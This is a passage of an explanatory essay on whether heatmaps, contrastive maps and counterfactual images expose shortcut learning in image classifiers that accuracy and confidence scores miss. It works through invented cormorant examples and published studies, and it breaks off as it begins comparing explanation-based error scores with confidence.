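# Whether explanation methods reveal reliability problems in image classifiers that accuracy and confidence scores miss

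## What accuracy and confidence measure, and what they leave out

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. It might assign a photograph to one of 200 species of bird, or a chest X-ray to "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers train them on labelled images, adjusting millions of internal weights until the outputs match the labels, and then judge them mainly by accuracy and confidence. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a test set of labelled images kept out of training. Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to its answer for a single image.

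Accuracy and confidence don't show what in the image a classifier's answer depended on. A classifier can label a duck correctly because of its bill or because of the pond behind it, and the answer counts as correct either way. But a classifier that relies on the pond may mislabel a duck on a lawn. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods to identify what in the image, the model or the training data a prediction depended on. It is an open question how often these methods uncover problems that accuracy and confidence miss.

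### From scores to probabilities

The final layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class. These scores, or logits, can take any value, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$, and the sum runs over all classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

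The classifier answers with the most probable class. Its confidence in this example is 66.5%, a quantity that many papers call the maximum softmax probability. The class in second place is the runner-up class, and the margin is the gap between the two probabilities, here 0.42. (Some authors, including Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measure the margin between the logits instead, which would make it 1.) Entropy takes in the whole set of probabilities:

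$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. For three classes the maximum is 1.10, and the example's entropy is 0.83.

Confidence, margin and entropy are all computed from the same logits, so they carry much of the same information. In the ten-class experiment of *ShiftGuard* (2026), confidence and entropy ranked the test images almost identically, with a rank correlation that rounded to 1.000.

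### How well confidence predicts errors

A softmax output has the form of a probability, but that does not make it trustworthy. The exponential magnifies small differences between logits, so raising the top logit in the example from 2 to 3 raises confidence from 66.5% to 84%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91%. But the same paper established confidence as the standard baseline for detecting errors, because wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

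The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Confidence was therefore useful for ranking answers, but high confidence did not guarantee that an answer was right, since wrong answers still had an average confidence of 86%, 80% and 66% respectively.

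*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.848 and 0.884 for nine networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. On CIFAR-100, its two networks reached 0.875 and 0.885, hardly above the 2016 figure, though the networks date from about the same period. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the AUROC fell to 0.68 for one widely used network and to 0.55, which is close to guessing, for another.

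On ordinary images, though, confidence is hard to improve on as a way to detect errors, and it requires no extra computation. Kalita and Singh checked whether predictions stayed the same under slight rotation, blur and similar changes, and this detected errors less well than confidence in every model family they tried. An explanation method meant to catch wrong answers has to detect them better than confidence does.

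### What calibration can hide

Ranking is one thing to ask of a confidence score. Calibration is another: do the percentages mean what they appear to mean? Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the version in common use as

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = s) = s$$

A well-calibrated classifier is correct on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. Researchers check this by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The *ShiftGuard* network was overconfident, as is common, with a mean confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4% on a set of 1,000 images. Its confidence scores still separated correct predictions from errors well, with an AUROC of 0.923.

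Now consider a bin from another classifier that contains 100 photographs of birds, each with a confidence of about 45%, and suppose 45 of the answers are correct. Calibration in this bin is perfect, but it is calculated only from the confidence and correctness of each answer, not from what the classifier relied on. Suppose the classifier answered "gull" every time because the picture contained open water, regardless of the bird. Fifty of the photographs come from the coast, where 40 of the birds are gulls, and fifty from inland lakes, where 5 are, which gives the 45 correct answers. If the classifier is then used only at the lakes, its confidence stays at 45% while its accuracy on such photographs drops to 10%.

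A model can ignore parts of its input and remain well calibrated. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with coins. A calibrated predictor may give heads a probability of 50% because the coin is fair, or because the predictor cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases.

There is a name for the damage. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split a classifier's expected loss into three parts:

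$$\text{expected loss} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

Grouping loss arises when images with the same confidence have different true chances of a correct answer. In the gull example, with squared error as the measure, the total loss in the bin is 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475, and calibration loss is zero. The coast and lake accuracies each differ from the average by 0.35, so grouping loss is at least 0.35², or 0.1225, about half of the total. A finer division, such as by bill shape, could reveal more. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate this lower bound by dividing images of equal confidence into regions according to the network's internal features. They found grouping loss in standard vision networks, notably when the data differed from the training data. Their estimate can show that a bin mixes unlike cases, but identifying the pond as the difference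 requires another method.

Another limit of the common definition of calibration is that it covers only the predicted class, which matters when predictions are uncertain. If a classifier gives one species 45% and another 40%, good calibration is evidence that the 45% is reliable, but not that the 40% is.

### Two reliability problems

People who rely on a classifier risk accepting a wrong answer, or a right answer reached for a reason that will fail in other cases. The answer can be right or wrong and the reason can be sound or unsound, which gives four combinations.

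| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Right species, from the bird | Right species, from the pond |
| Incorrect answer | Wrong species, from the bird | Wrong species, from the pond |

*Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses the same grid for a network that labelled people in photographs as male or female. In one picture, the network was correct, but the explanation highlighted the man's bicycle. In another, the explanation highlighted a man's beard, a reasonable basis for the label, but the network was wrong.

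Accuracy separates the top row from the bottom row, provided that someone has labelled the images. Confidence needs no labels, but it separates the rows imperfectly. Neither measure separates the columns. Cases in the top right cell are troublesome because a correct answer gives nobody a reason to investigate, so they go unnoticed whether confidence is high or low. If confidence is low and the runner-up is a similar species, a reviewer will naturally attribute the low score to the resemblance between the birds.

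The grid is also only as reliable as the highlighted regions used to sort the images. Gao and colleagues had people judge whether those regions were sufficient to classify the picture and free of irrelevant objects.

### Why an ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut

The pond is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no proper connection with the task. Many papers call this a spurious feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two origins. Some shortcuts reflect patterns in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Others come from how people collected the data, such as one photographer's signature appearing only on the waterbird images. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task. The pond would be relevant to a classifier meant to recognise habitats, and the bird would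 be the shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy experiment to show how a network can score well by learning an unintended rule. A small network was trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It learned position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing on images where shape and position were no longer linked.

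The test set with the old arrangement could not have revealed this, because all three rules give correct answers on it. Engineers usually create test sets with the same flaw by splitting one collection of images at random, so any accidental link between a feature and a label in the training images also appears in the test images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that the same is true of the validation images engineers use to choose between models. Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem, since people normally measure it on the same images.

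A good test score also doesn't show which rule a network has learned, even when a sound rule was available. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the random steps of training. Networks with equivalent test scores behaved quite differently under conditions closer to real use.

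Measuring accuracy separately on subgroups of the test images can expose a shortcut. If 950 of 1,000 test photographs show birds against their usual background and 50 do not, a classifier that uses only the background scores 95% overall and zero on the 50. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this contrast as average error against worst-group error, where a group is a combination of label and spurious feature. To compute worst-group error, somebody must already have suspected the background and labelled it in every image. Images from a second source can also expose the shortcut, if they exist and were not affected by the same accident that created it. Explanation methods can help most when nobody suspects a particular feature and no second source is available.

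### What an explanation has to prove

Explanation methods fall into a few families. Heatmaps score each region of an image by its importance to the output. Local surrogates are much simpler, human-readable models that approximate the classifier around a single image. Counterfactual images show a small change that would have changed the prediction. Concept methods measure how strongly the output responds to a human-defined concept, such as stripes. Other methods identify the training images that most influenced a prediction.

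All of these explanation methods can mislead, because an explanation can look reasonable to a person (be plausible) without showing what the model used (being faithful). If a classifier recognizes ducks by the pond around them, a heatmap that highlights the duck is plausible but false. A heatmap that highlights the water looks like a malfunction, but it gives the user the information they need. In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue that people expect a sensible explanation to accompany a sensible decision, as it usually does in conversation, but that nothing guarantees this link in a machine. In their earlier study with neurosurgeons, the doctors preferred heatmaps that missed relevant features to heatmaps that included irrelevant ones, which they found confusing to interpret. This preference is unhelpful for finding shortcuts, because a faithful heatmap would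 show a shortcut as an irrelevant feature.

One test of any claim that an explanation method has found a reliability problem is whether the explanation adds anything to accuracy and confidence. For wrong answers, this can be tested directly. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compares an error score based partly on the margin with the same score after heatmap information is added. For shortcuts, the explanation should point to something that the available accuracy figures would not have revealed.

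The second test is how often the method raises a false alarm by pointing to a feature the model does not rely on. Checking this requires knowing what the model relies on, so experimenters often plant a shortcut themselves. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a patch on a growing share of the dog pictures in the training set. As the share rose, accuracy fell on ships with the patch and on dogs without it, which confirmed, without using an explanation, that the network had come to depend on the patch. Testing the method on models without a planted shortcut is just as important, because a method that always blamed the background would catch every background shortcut but also flag every sound model. Suppose that 5 classifiers in 100 have a shortcut, and that a method finds all 5 but also flags a fifth of the sound ones. It then produces 24 warnings, 19 of them false.

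## Correct but hesitant predictions: telling similar birds apart

When a classifier relies on something other than the bird, the problem is hardest to notice if its answer is correct and its confidence is low. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "cormorant A" with 45% confidence and gives 37% to cormorant B, a close relative. The answer counts fully towards accuracy, and the resemblance between the two species seems to explain the low confidence, so nobody has a reason to check which parts of the photograph the classifier used.

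When a classifier relies on a shortcut, a real resemblance between two classes can lead people to overlook it, and the classifier's outputs will not reveal the mistake. This does not imply that shortcuts are more common among hesitant predictions than among confident ones.

### Two classifiers with identical outputs

Two invented classifiers choose among five species. Given a photograph of cormorant A on a rocky shore, both produce logits of 2.0 for A, 1.8 for B and 0 for each of the other three. The exponentials are 7.39 for A, 6.05 for B and 1 for each of the other three, which add up to 16.44. Both classifiers therefore assign a probability of 0.45 to A, 0.37 to B and 0.06 to each of the rest. The margin between A and B is 0.08, and the entropy is 1.24 nats out of a possible 1.61.

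The classifiers differ in where their scores come from. In the shore classifier, the rocks contribute 1.8 of A's 2.0 points and the bird only 0.2. In the bird classifier, every point comes from the bird. The example assumes that contributions add up, which is only roughly true of a real network. We now remove the shore from the photograph and leave the bird.

| | Shore classifier | Bird classifier |
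|---|---|---|
| Score for A | 1.8 from the shore, 0.2 from the bird | 2.0 from the bird |
| Score for B | 1.8 from the bird | 1.8 from the bird |
| Probabilities of A and B, whole photograph | 0.45 and 0.37 | 0.45 and 0.37 |
| Probabilities of A and B, shore removed | 0.12 and 0.59 | 0.45 and 0.37 |

The shore classifier switches to B because the bird's own appearance favoured B by 1.8 to 0.2, but the bird classifier's prediction does not change. The two classifiers' original outputs were identical, so no score computed from them could have told the classifiers apart. Their accuracy and calibration over a whole test set could also match if nearly all the test photographs of A come from rocky shores.

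Many systems refer uncertain predictions to a person, and a confidence of 45% would fall below most thresholds. With a threshold of 50%, the reviewer would look at the photograph, recognise cormorant A, confirm the label and move on. The reviewer would do exactly the same with the bird classifier, because the low score indicates doubt but not what the prediction was based on. The review therefore settles the label of one image without testing the classifier.

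If the next cormorant A is standing on a harbour wall with no rocks in view, and its plumage produces the same scores, the shore classifier predicts B with 59% confidence. This wrong prediction is above the threshold, so nobody reviews it. Under this rule, a person reviews the photograph that the classifier got right but not the one it got wrong. The objection holds where a person checks every image and the classifier only makes suggestions, since an unsound reason then takes up the reviewer's time but need not cause errors.

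### Why heatmaps for similar classes look alike

In the example, removing the shore showed whether the classifier relied on it, but somebody had to suspect the shore first. A heatmap should highlight it without that suspicion. One of the most popular ways to make a heatmap is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records how strongly the detector responded at each place. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the detectors respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and the feature maps still preserve the patterns' positions.

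For a chosen class $c$, the method starts from the logit $y^c$, before the softmax. It computes the gradient of this logit at every position of every feature map, which measures how much the logit would rise if the detector responded slightly more strongly there. Averaging the gradients over each map then gives one weight per detector:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

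Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the response of detector $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets any negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The result is a small grid, which software stretches to the size of the photograph and overlays on it in colour. The grid is 14 by 14 in the two older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mention.

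Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrated Grad-CAM on a picture of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" covered the cat and the map for "boxer" covered the dog. Those two classes occupy different parts of the picture, whereas two species of cormorant are possible labels for the same bird. Wang and Vasconcelos (2019) note in *Deliberative Explanations* that Grad-CAM maps for photographs of single birds often cover much of the bird and vary little between the most probable classes.

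An invented example shows why. One detector responds to dark plumage, with a strength of 5 on the bird's body, and another responds to bill shape, with a strength of 2 on the head. Their weights are 0.9 and 0.3 for cormorant A, and 0.8 and 0.1 for cormorant B. The map for A therefore has a value of 4.5 on the body and 0.6 on the bill, and the map for B has 4.0 and 0.2. Since software rescales each map to its own maximum before colouring it, a viewer sees two bright bodies, each with a faint bill. The plumage dominates both maps because it separates cormorants from all the other birds. Subtracting the map for B from the map for A leaves 0.5 on the body and 0.4 on the bill, so the bill accounts for nearly half of what favours A over B. A viewer could not tell this from either map alone.

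The formula also sets negative values to zero, which discards the evidence against a class. When two classes are close, that evidence matters as much as the evidence for the class. Averaging the gradients causes another problem, because it gives a detector the same weight everywhere in the image. A detector of dark textures that responds to both plumage and wet rock will therefore highlight both. If only its response to the plumage affected the logit, the highlighted rock is a false alarm. HiResCAM, a variant described by Cai (2025) in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, instead multiplies each response by its own gradient. The two methods agree when the chosen layer feeds directly into a final averaging step, as it does in many newer networks.

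Similar maps are not always a failure. In the shore classifier, nine tenths of A's score comes from the rocks, so a faithful Grad-CAM map for A would highlight the rocks, and that map alone would be cause for concern. Similarity becomes a problem when the evidence that decides between the species is a small part of the evidence for either.

### Contrasting the answer with its rivals

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, replace the question "why this class?" with "why this class and not the others?" Their method takes the explanation for the target class $t$ and subtracts the explanations for all other classes, with larger weights for stronger rivals:

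$$\phi^t_{\text{contrast}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} w_s\,\phi^s, \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{y_k}}$$

In the cormorant photograph, B receives a weight of 0.67 and each of the other three species 0.11. For the shore classifier, the rocks score +1.8 in favour of A, and the bird scores 0.2 − 0.67 × 1.8, or about −1.0. For the bird classifier, the bird scores +0.8 and the rocks zero. Both totals are about +0.8 because the two classifiers produce the same logits, but the contrast shows that the bird supports the answer in the bird classifier and counts against it in the shore classifier.

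Computing this does not require a separate map for every class. Wang and Wang prove that, for most methods that rely on gradients, the contrast amounts to starting from the probability after the softmax instead of the logit before it. Cai writes the same result for Grad-CAM, before the step that removes negative values, as

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}}\right)$$

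where $E^{\text{pre}}$ is the map from the logit and $E^{\text{post}}$ the map from the probability. The formula also explains why contrastive maps fade at very high confidence. If $p_c$ is almost 1, every other $p_k$ is almost 0 and so is the whole sum. In Cai's example, a network labelled a picture "axolotl" with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the map from the probability failed to highlight the animal. Hesitant predictions don't have this problem, so they suit the method well.

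Wang and Wang tested whether the highlighted regions affect the classifier's decision. They used five image sets of similar-looking classes (birds, aircraft, dishes, flowers and cars) and kept only images whose runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. For each image, they preserved the pixels that a map marked as evidence for a class, blurred the rest, and measured each of the top two classes' share of their combined probability. On CUB-200, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, the runner-up's share started at 0.29. It rose to 0.41 when they preserved the pixels chosen by ordinary Grad-CAM, and to 0.78 with those chosen by the contrastive version. The ordinary maps did worst on birds. On the other four sets, the share reached 0.54 to 0.67 with ordinary maps and 0.81 to 0.89 with contrastive ones.

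Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) independently reproduced the result in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They trained their own network on the same bird images and obtained 0.46 and 0.76. However, their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals, presumably because Wang and Wang had not described how they turned the numbers into colours. Two teams could therefore agree on which pixels matter and still show readers noticeably different images.

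*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a real example of a correct but hesitant prediction. A network called GoogleNet correctly labelled a picture of a screwdriver, with a confidence of 0.49 against 0.38 for "syringe". The Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were almost identical. The contrastive maps highlighted the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe", which helps explain the hesitation. The same network labelled another picture of a screwdriver "syringe", with a confidence of 0.50 against 0.38 for "screwdriver".

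Xie and colleagues first group the classes that often appear together among a network's top answers, then contrast the classes within each group. They showed 120 students the heatmaps for two rival labels and asked which map belonged to which label. The maps came from RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records the effect on the output. RISE had outperformed Grad-CAM and LIME, a local surrogate method, in their tests of faithfulness. Students with experience of training networks matched 45% of the ordinary maps correctly and 83% of the contrastive ones, while first-year students matched 40% and 75%. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary maps did not help students tell the classes apart. Matching the maps correctly shows that a student understands which pixels favour which label, but it doesn't require the student to judge whether those pixels are a good reason for choosing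 that label.

Only one image in these studies hints that a classifier favored a species for a bad reason. Eriksson and colleagues show it among images for which three species each had a probability above 0.1. The contrastive map for the leading class concentrates on a few spots of background, and they suggest that the network may be using pixels outside the bird. A classifier that relied on the shore rather than the bird would produce the same pattern, but they did not remove the spots to see whether the prediction changed, so this could equally be a false alarm.

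Contrast can also hide evidence that a reviewer needs to see. If the rocks in the example instead raised the scores of both cormorants by 1.5, and the bird added 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, the outputs would be the same as before. A map that subtracts only the strongest rival, which Wang and Wang call max contrast, would give the rocks a score of exactly zero, so the prediction would appear to depend entirely on the bird. Yet removing the rocks would cut the confidence from 45% to 27%, because they help the model distinguish cormorants from the other three species. The weighted version does better here, giving the rocks +0.5 and the bird +0.3, because the other species still carry a third of the weight. If B were the only serious rival, the rocks would almost disappear from that map too.

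### Deliberative explanations: which region, and which two species?

Wang and Vasconcelos instead tried to explain the hesitation itself. Their deliberative explanations list what they call insecurities, each consisting of an image region and a pair of classes it could belong to. In their leading example, the network labels a bird "Pelagic Cormorant", and the explanation lists six insecurities. Some involve a second cormorant species, but others involve ravens. One region covers black legs and a solid black, fan-shaped tail, which the Common Raven and the White-necked Raven share. The pair of classes depends on the region, so it need not include the network's prediction for the whole bird.

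To produce the list, the method computes an attribution map for every class, which measures how much each location contributed to that class's probability. It computes one more map for a difficulty score. The simplest difficulty score is 1 minus the confidence, so 0.55 for the invented cormorant. Another is the entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A third, the hardness score, comes from a separate network trained alongside the classifier to predict which images it will find hard. At each location the method picks the three classes with the largest attributions, and for every pair $(a, b)$ that occurs among them it multiplies three maps:

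$$m^{(a,b)}_{ij} = m^a_{ij} \times m^b_{ij} \times m^s_{ij}$$

The last factor is the difficulty map. A location with attributions of 0.8 for one species and 0.7 for the other, and a difficulty of 0.9, scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50. Another location with the same values, except an attribution of only 0.1 for the second species, scores 0.07. A threshold of 0.3, for example, keeps the first location and drops the second. The remaining locations form the region.

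Multiplication is a sensible way to find evidence that two classes share, but a poor way to find a shortcut that favours only one of them. In the original shore classifier, the rocks support A and do nothing for B, so the product at the rocks cannot be large however much the answer depended on them, and the insecurities would leave out the shore. If the rocks raised both cormorants' scores, they would appear among the insecurities. The method is therefore roughly the reverse of max contrast, because it can reveal a shared shortcut but tends to miss an exclusive one.

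To evaluate such explanations, Wang and Vasconcelos needed to know which features were truly ambiguous. For the birds, they used the annotations that accompany CUB-200, in which people have marked 15 body parts and described their colour, shape and pattern. They counted a part as ambiguous between two species if its descriptions in the two were among the most similar 20% of all such combinations. For scenes, they used ADE20K, a set of pictures with more than a thousand scene categories and outlines of the objects in them. They counted an object, such as a wall or a window, as ambiguous between two kinds of scene if it was common in both. On each dataset, they explained the 100 test images with the highest difficulty scores.

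On the birds, randomly chosen regions had a precision of about 20%, and all versions of the method did substantially better. The hardness score gave the best results. On the scenes, the measure was the area shared by the predicted region and the annotated object, divided by the total area they cover. It averaged 23.8% with the hardness score, 21.8% with 1 minus confidence and 20.7% with entropy. A more elaborate attribution formula that also accounts for the output's curvature reached 24.3%. Leaving out the difficulty map lowered the score only from 23.8% to 23.3%, less than the variation between repeated runs. On scenes, at least, the method's performance came mostly from finding places where two classes were both plausible.

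Wang and Vasconcelos also showed the regions to crowd workers and asked them to pick the two ambiguous classes out of five. The workers chose the same pair as the algorithm for 51.9% of the regions, compared with 26.3% of random crops of the same size. They agreed with one another on 59.4% of the regions and 33.7% of the crops. The method therefore finds regions that people also find ambiguous.

It is less clear whether the network hesitated for that reason. The standard for birds came from human annotations of what the species have in common, not from the network, so an explanation scores well when it is plausible. All 15 annotated parts lie on the bird, so a region of shoreline could never count as correct, even if the network had depended on it. Wang and Vasconcelos interpret the results as a sign that the network's deliberation resembles human reasoning, but the results are weak evidence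 for that because only humanlike regions could score well. Differences between the networks' scores should be interpreted with the same caution. ResNet50 and VGG16 classified the birds about equally well, but ResNet50's insecurities matched the annotations much better, which may mean that it used more sensible features or only that its maps were tidier.

### Images that would have restored the confidence

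A heatmap can only highlight parts of an image, so it is little help when the classifier's confidence is low because the whole photograph is too dark or noisy. Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, therefore generate a counterfactual image, a similar picture on which the classifier would have been confident. Comparing the two images should then show what was wrong with the original.

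Their measure of confidence, called competency, is the top softmax probability multiplied by an estimate of how likely the image is to resemble the training data. They calibrate the result on separate images. They used two datasets, one of simulated lunar terrain and one of German speed limit signs. For each dataset, they assembled 600 low-competency images, 100 for each of six known causes: an unfamiliar object or sign, altered brightness, altered contrast, altered saturation, added noise, and pixelation.

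Five methods generated the counterfactuals. The most reliable uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The method adjusts the code until the competency is high enough, and it succeeded on 98.3% of the lunar images and all of the road signs. Rebuilding the image without adjusting the code succeeded on 88.7% of the lunar images and 74.7% of the road signs. Adjusting the pixels directly succeeded on 80.0% and 98.3%, but the results often looked almost the same as the originals, and the differences were generally unrelated to the true cause. A counterfactual counted as a success if the score went up, even if it explained nothing, so the success rate is weak evidence of the explanation's quality.

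In a more demanding test, Pohland and Tomlin asked a language model, the 11-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, to name the cause in words. They gave it a description of the training data and the problem image, with or without a counterfactual.

| Share of correct explanations | Lunar terrain | Speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Original image only | 18.8% | 19.0% |
| With a counterfactual (three methods) | 34.7–37.2% | 29.2–30.8% |
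| Original image only, after further training | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| With a counterfactual, after further training | 95.7–96.7% | 99.5–100% |

Most of the improvement came from noise, which the language model identified in 6% of the lunar images without a counterfactual and in 73–82% with one. For pixelation, the counterfactual made the explanations slightly worse. For the unfamiliar road sign, a 20 km/h limit missing from the training data, the model was right 2% of the time without a counterfactual and at most 1% with one. The autoencoder had replaced the unfamiliar digit with a familiar one. This change was informative, but the language model rarely identified it. LLaMA 3.2 is small and dated by the standards of late 2026, so a current model might well do better. A separate doubt is that, after further training on a few thousand images paired with explanations, the model could recognise noise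 from the image alone and hardly needed the classifier's counterfactuals.

Each of the six causes involves a problem with the image or a gap in the training data, whereas the cormorant photograph is sharp, familiar and still ambiguous. A counterfactual could in principle help there too. If the rocks in the photograph were made more prominent, and their contribution rose from 1.8 to 3.0, the shore classifier's confidence in A would rise from 45% to 73% with no change to the bird. A reviewer who compared the two pictures would have good reason to worry. Pohland and Tomlin did not look for such cases.

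### When it is unclear what "correct" means

The cormorant example has one right answer, because a bird belongs to one species even if the photograph makes it hard to tell which. Many of the images on which researchers test explanation methods have no single right answer. ImageNet still gives each picture only one label, and *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (Kertész, 2021) lists several problems with this. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, although people use both words for the same computer. One picture shows a breakwater and a seashore with equal prominence, but only "breakwater" counts as correct. A picture labelled "plate" might deserve a different label if food covered the plate, and one labelled "restaurant" also contains desks, plates and bottles.

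In such cases, a hesitant prediction may have no hidden cause. A classifier that gives 48% to "laptop" and 46% to "notebook" has recognised the object, and whether its answer counts as correct is nearly random. The breakwater example is harder to interpret because water is valid evidence for the class "seashore". A heatmap that highlights the water may show a sound reason for the runner-up and an irrelevant one for the answer.

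Kertész estimated the scale of the problem with ten networks and a statistical technique that infers labelling errors from their predictions. Of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the procedure changed the labels of 3,565 and removed another 2,471, about 12% altogether. The measured accuracy of one network, EfficientNet-B0, rose from 76.2% to 86.6% without retraining. Part of that gain is circular, because the network's own predictions were used to correct the labels. Four larger networks that were not used in the cleaning gained between 2.5 and 5.2 percentage points, though they also had less room to improve.

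Heatmaps played a small part in the cleaning. The procedure marked an image for removal if most of the networks failed to include its label among their top five predictions. But it kept the image if heatmaps from a network that had succeeded put high values on at least 1% of the box around the labelled object. Kertész required two out of three Grad-CAM-style methods to agree, because their results varied too much to rely on one alone. The rule assumes that a network is right for a good reason if its heatmaps highlight the object. Wang and Wang warn against that assumption, since a model may rely on unexpected features and the object's area is not necessarily the "correct" one.

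Anyone studying correct but hesitant predictions needs to check the labels first, because duplicate classes and multiple objects are probably more common among low-confidence images. An unchecked sample of "correct" predictions from these images would mix real doubt about species with ambiguity over class names.

### Bad reasons or displayed ambiguity?

The clearest bad reason behind a correct answer in these studies came from a method that looks for sufficient evidence. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), Chockler, Kelly and Kroening define an explanation as a smallest set of pixels that still produces the same top label when a plain colour covers everything else. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and their tool found three such sets. Two overlapped the racket. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, which the network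 labelled "racket" with a confidence of 0.25, slightly higher than the 0.23 or so for the pieces that contained the racket. (These figures describe the fragments, and the network may have been far more confident about the whole photograph.)

A tool that stopped after one explanation could easily have returned part of the racket and missed the shorts. More than nine in ten of 3,923 ImageNet pictures had at least two explanations that did not overlap. Nearly half still did when Chockler and colleagues required each explanation to keep 90% of the original confidence. A correct answer may therefore have both a sound reason and an unsound one.

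Finding that the shorts are sufficient does not establish that the network relied on them. With the shorts covered, it might give the same answer with the same confidence, because the racket is also enough. Removing the shore in the cormorant example tested whether the answer stayed the same without that feature. Only a test of this sort can show that a correct prediction depended on something irrelevant. Its weakness is that a photograph with a blank patch is unlike anything in the training data. Wang and Wang tried three ways of filling the removed pixels, and on the birds the runner-up's share under contrastive Grad-CAM was 0.78, 0.76 and 0.77, so the choice made little difference there. All three fillings are artificial, though, so a photograph of the same bird in front of a harbour wall would be better evidence.

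None of these studies isolates correct, low-confidence predictions and then checks the reasons behind them. Wang and Vasconcelos chose the hardest images without separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and Wang, and later Eriksson and colleagues, required only a strong second-place class, so their images can include errors. The opening figure in Wang and Wang's paper, for example, shows an albatross that the network mistook for a fulmar. Pohland and Tomlin selected images by the cause of the low score. Xie and colleagues give one relevant example, a correctly identified screwdriver with a low score, but the prediction rests on the handle, which is a good reason to call it a screwdriver.

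These studies suggest that explanation methods mostly show what makes a prediction ambiguous. They can identify which part of a bird two species share, or which part leads the network to favor one species over the other. The blurring tests give good reason to believe that contrastive maps locate pixels that matter to the network. Contrastive maps could also expose a classifier that relies on the shore in the background instead of the bird, but none of these studies set out to find one.

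To test this directly, experimenters could plant a shortcut, such as a coloured mark on most of the training photographs of one cormorant species. From the test photographs that carry the mark, they would keep those that the classifier labels correctly with a confidence below, say, 60%, and check the labels by hand. They would then erase the mark to see which answers depended on it. To pass the test, an explanation method would have to flag those photographs but not the ones where two cormorant species merely look alike. The second requirement is harder to meet because all the selected photographs are ambiguous to the classifier, so a method that responds to ambiguity would flag them all.

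## Flagging likely errors automatically from explanations

When a classifier makes thousands of predictions a day, nobody can inspect a heatmap for each one. Several research groups have therefore tried to reduce each explanation to a number that can be used to flag likely errors. For a photo of a bird, this could be the share of the heatmap that falls on the bird. Such a number is useful only if it predicts errors better than the classifier's confidence score does.

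### A fair comparison with confidence

AUROC works for any score, not just confidence. It is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right prediction scores higher, as five invented predictions show:

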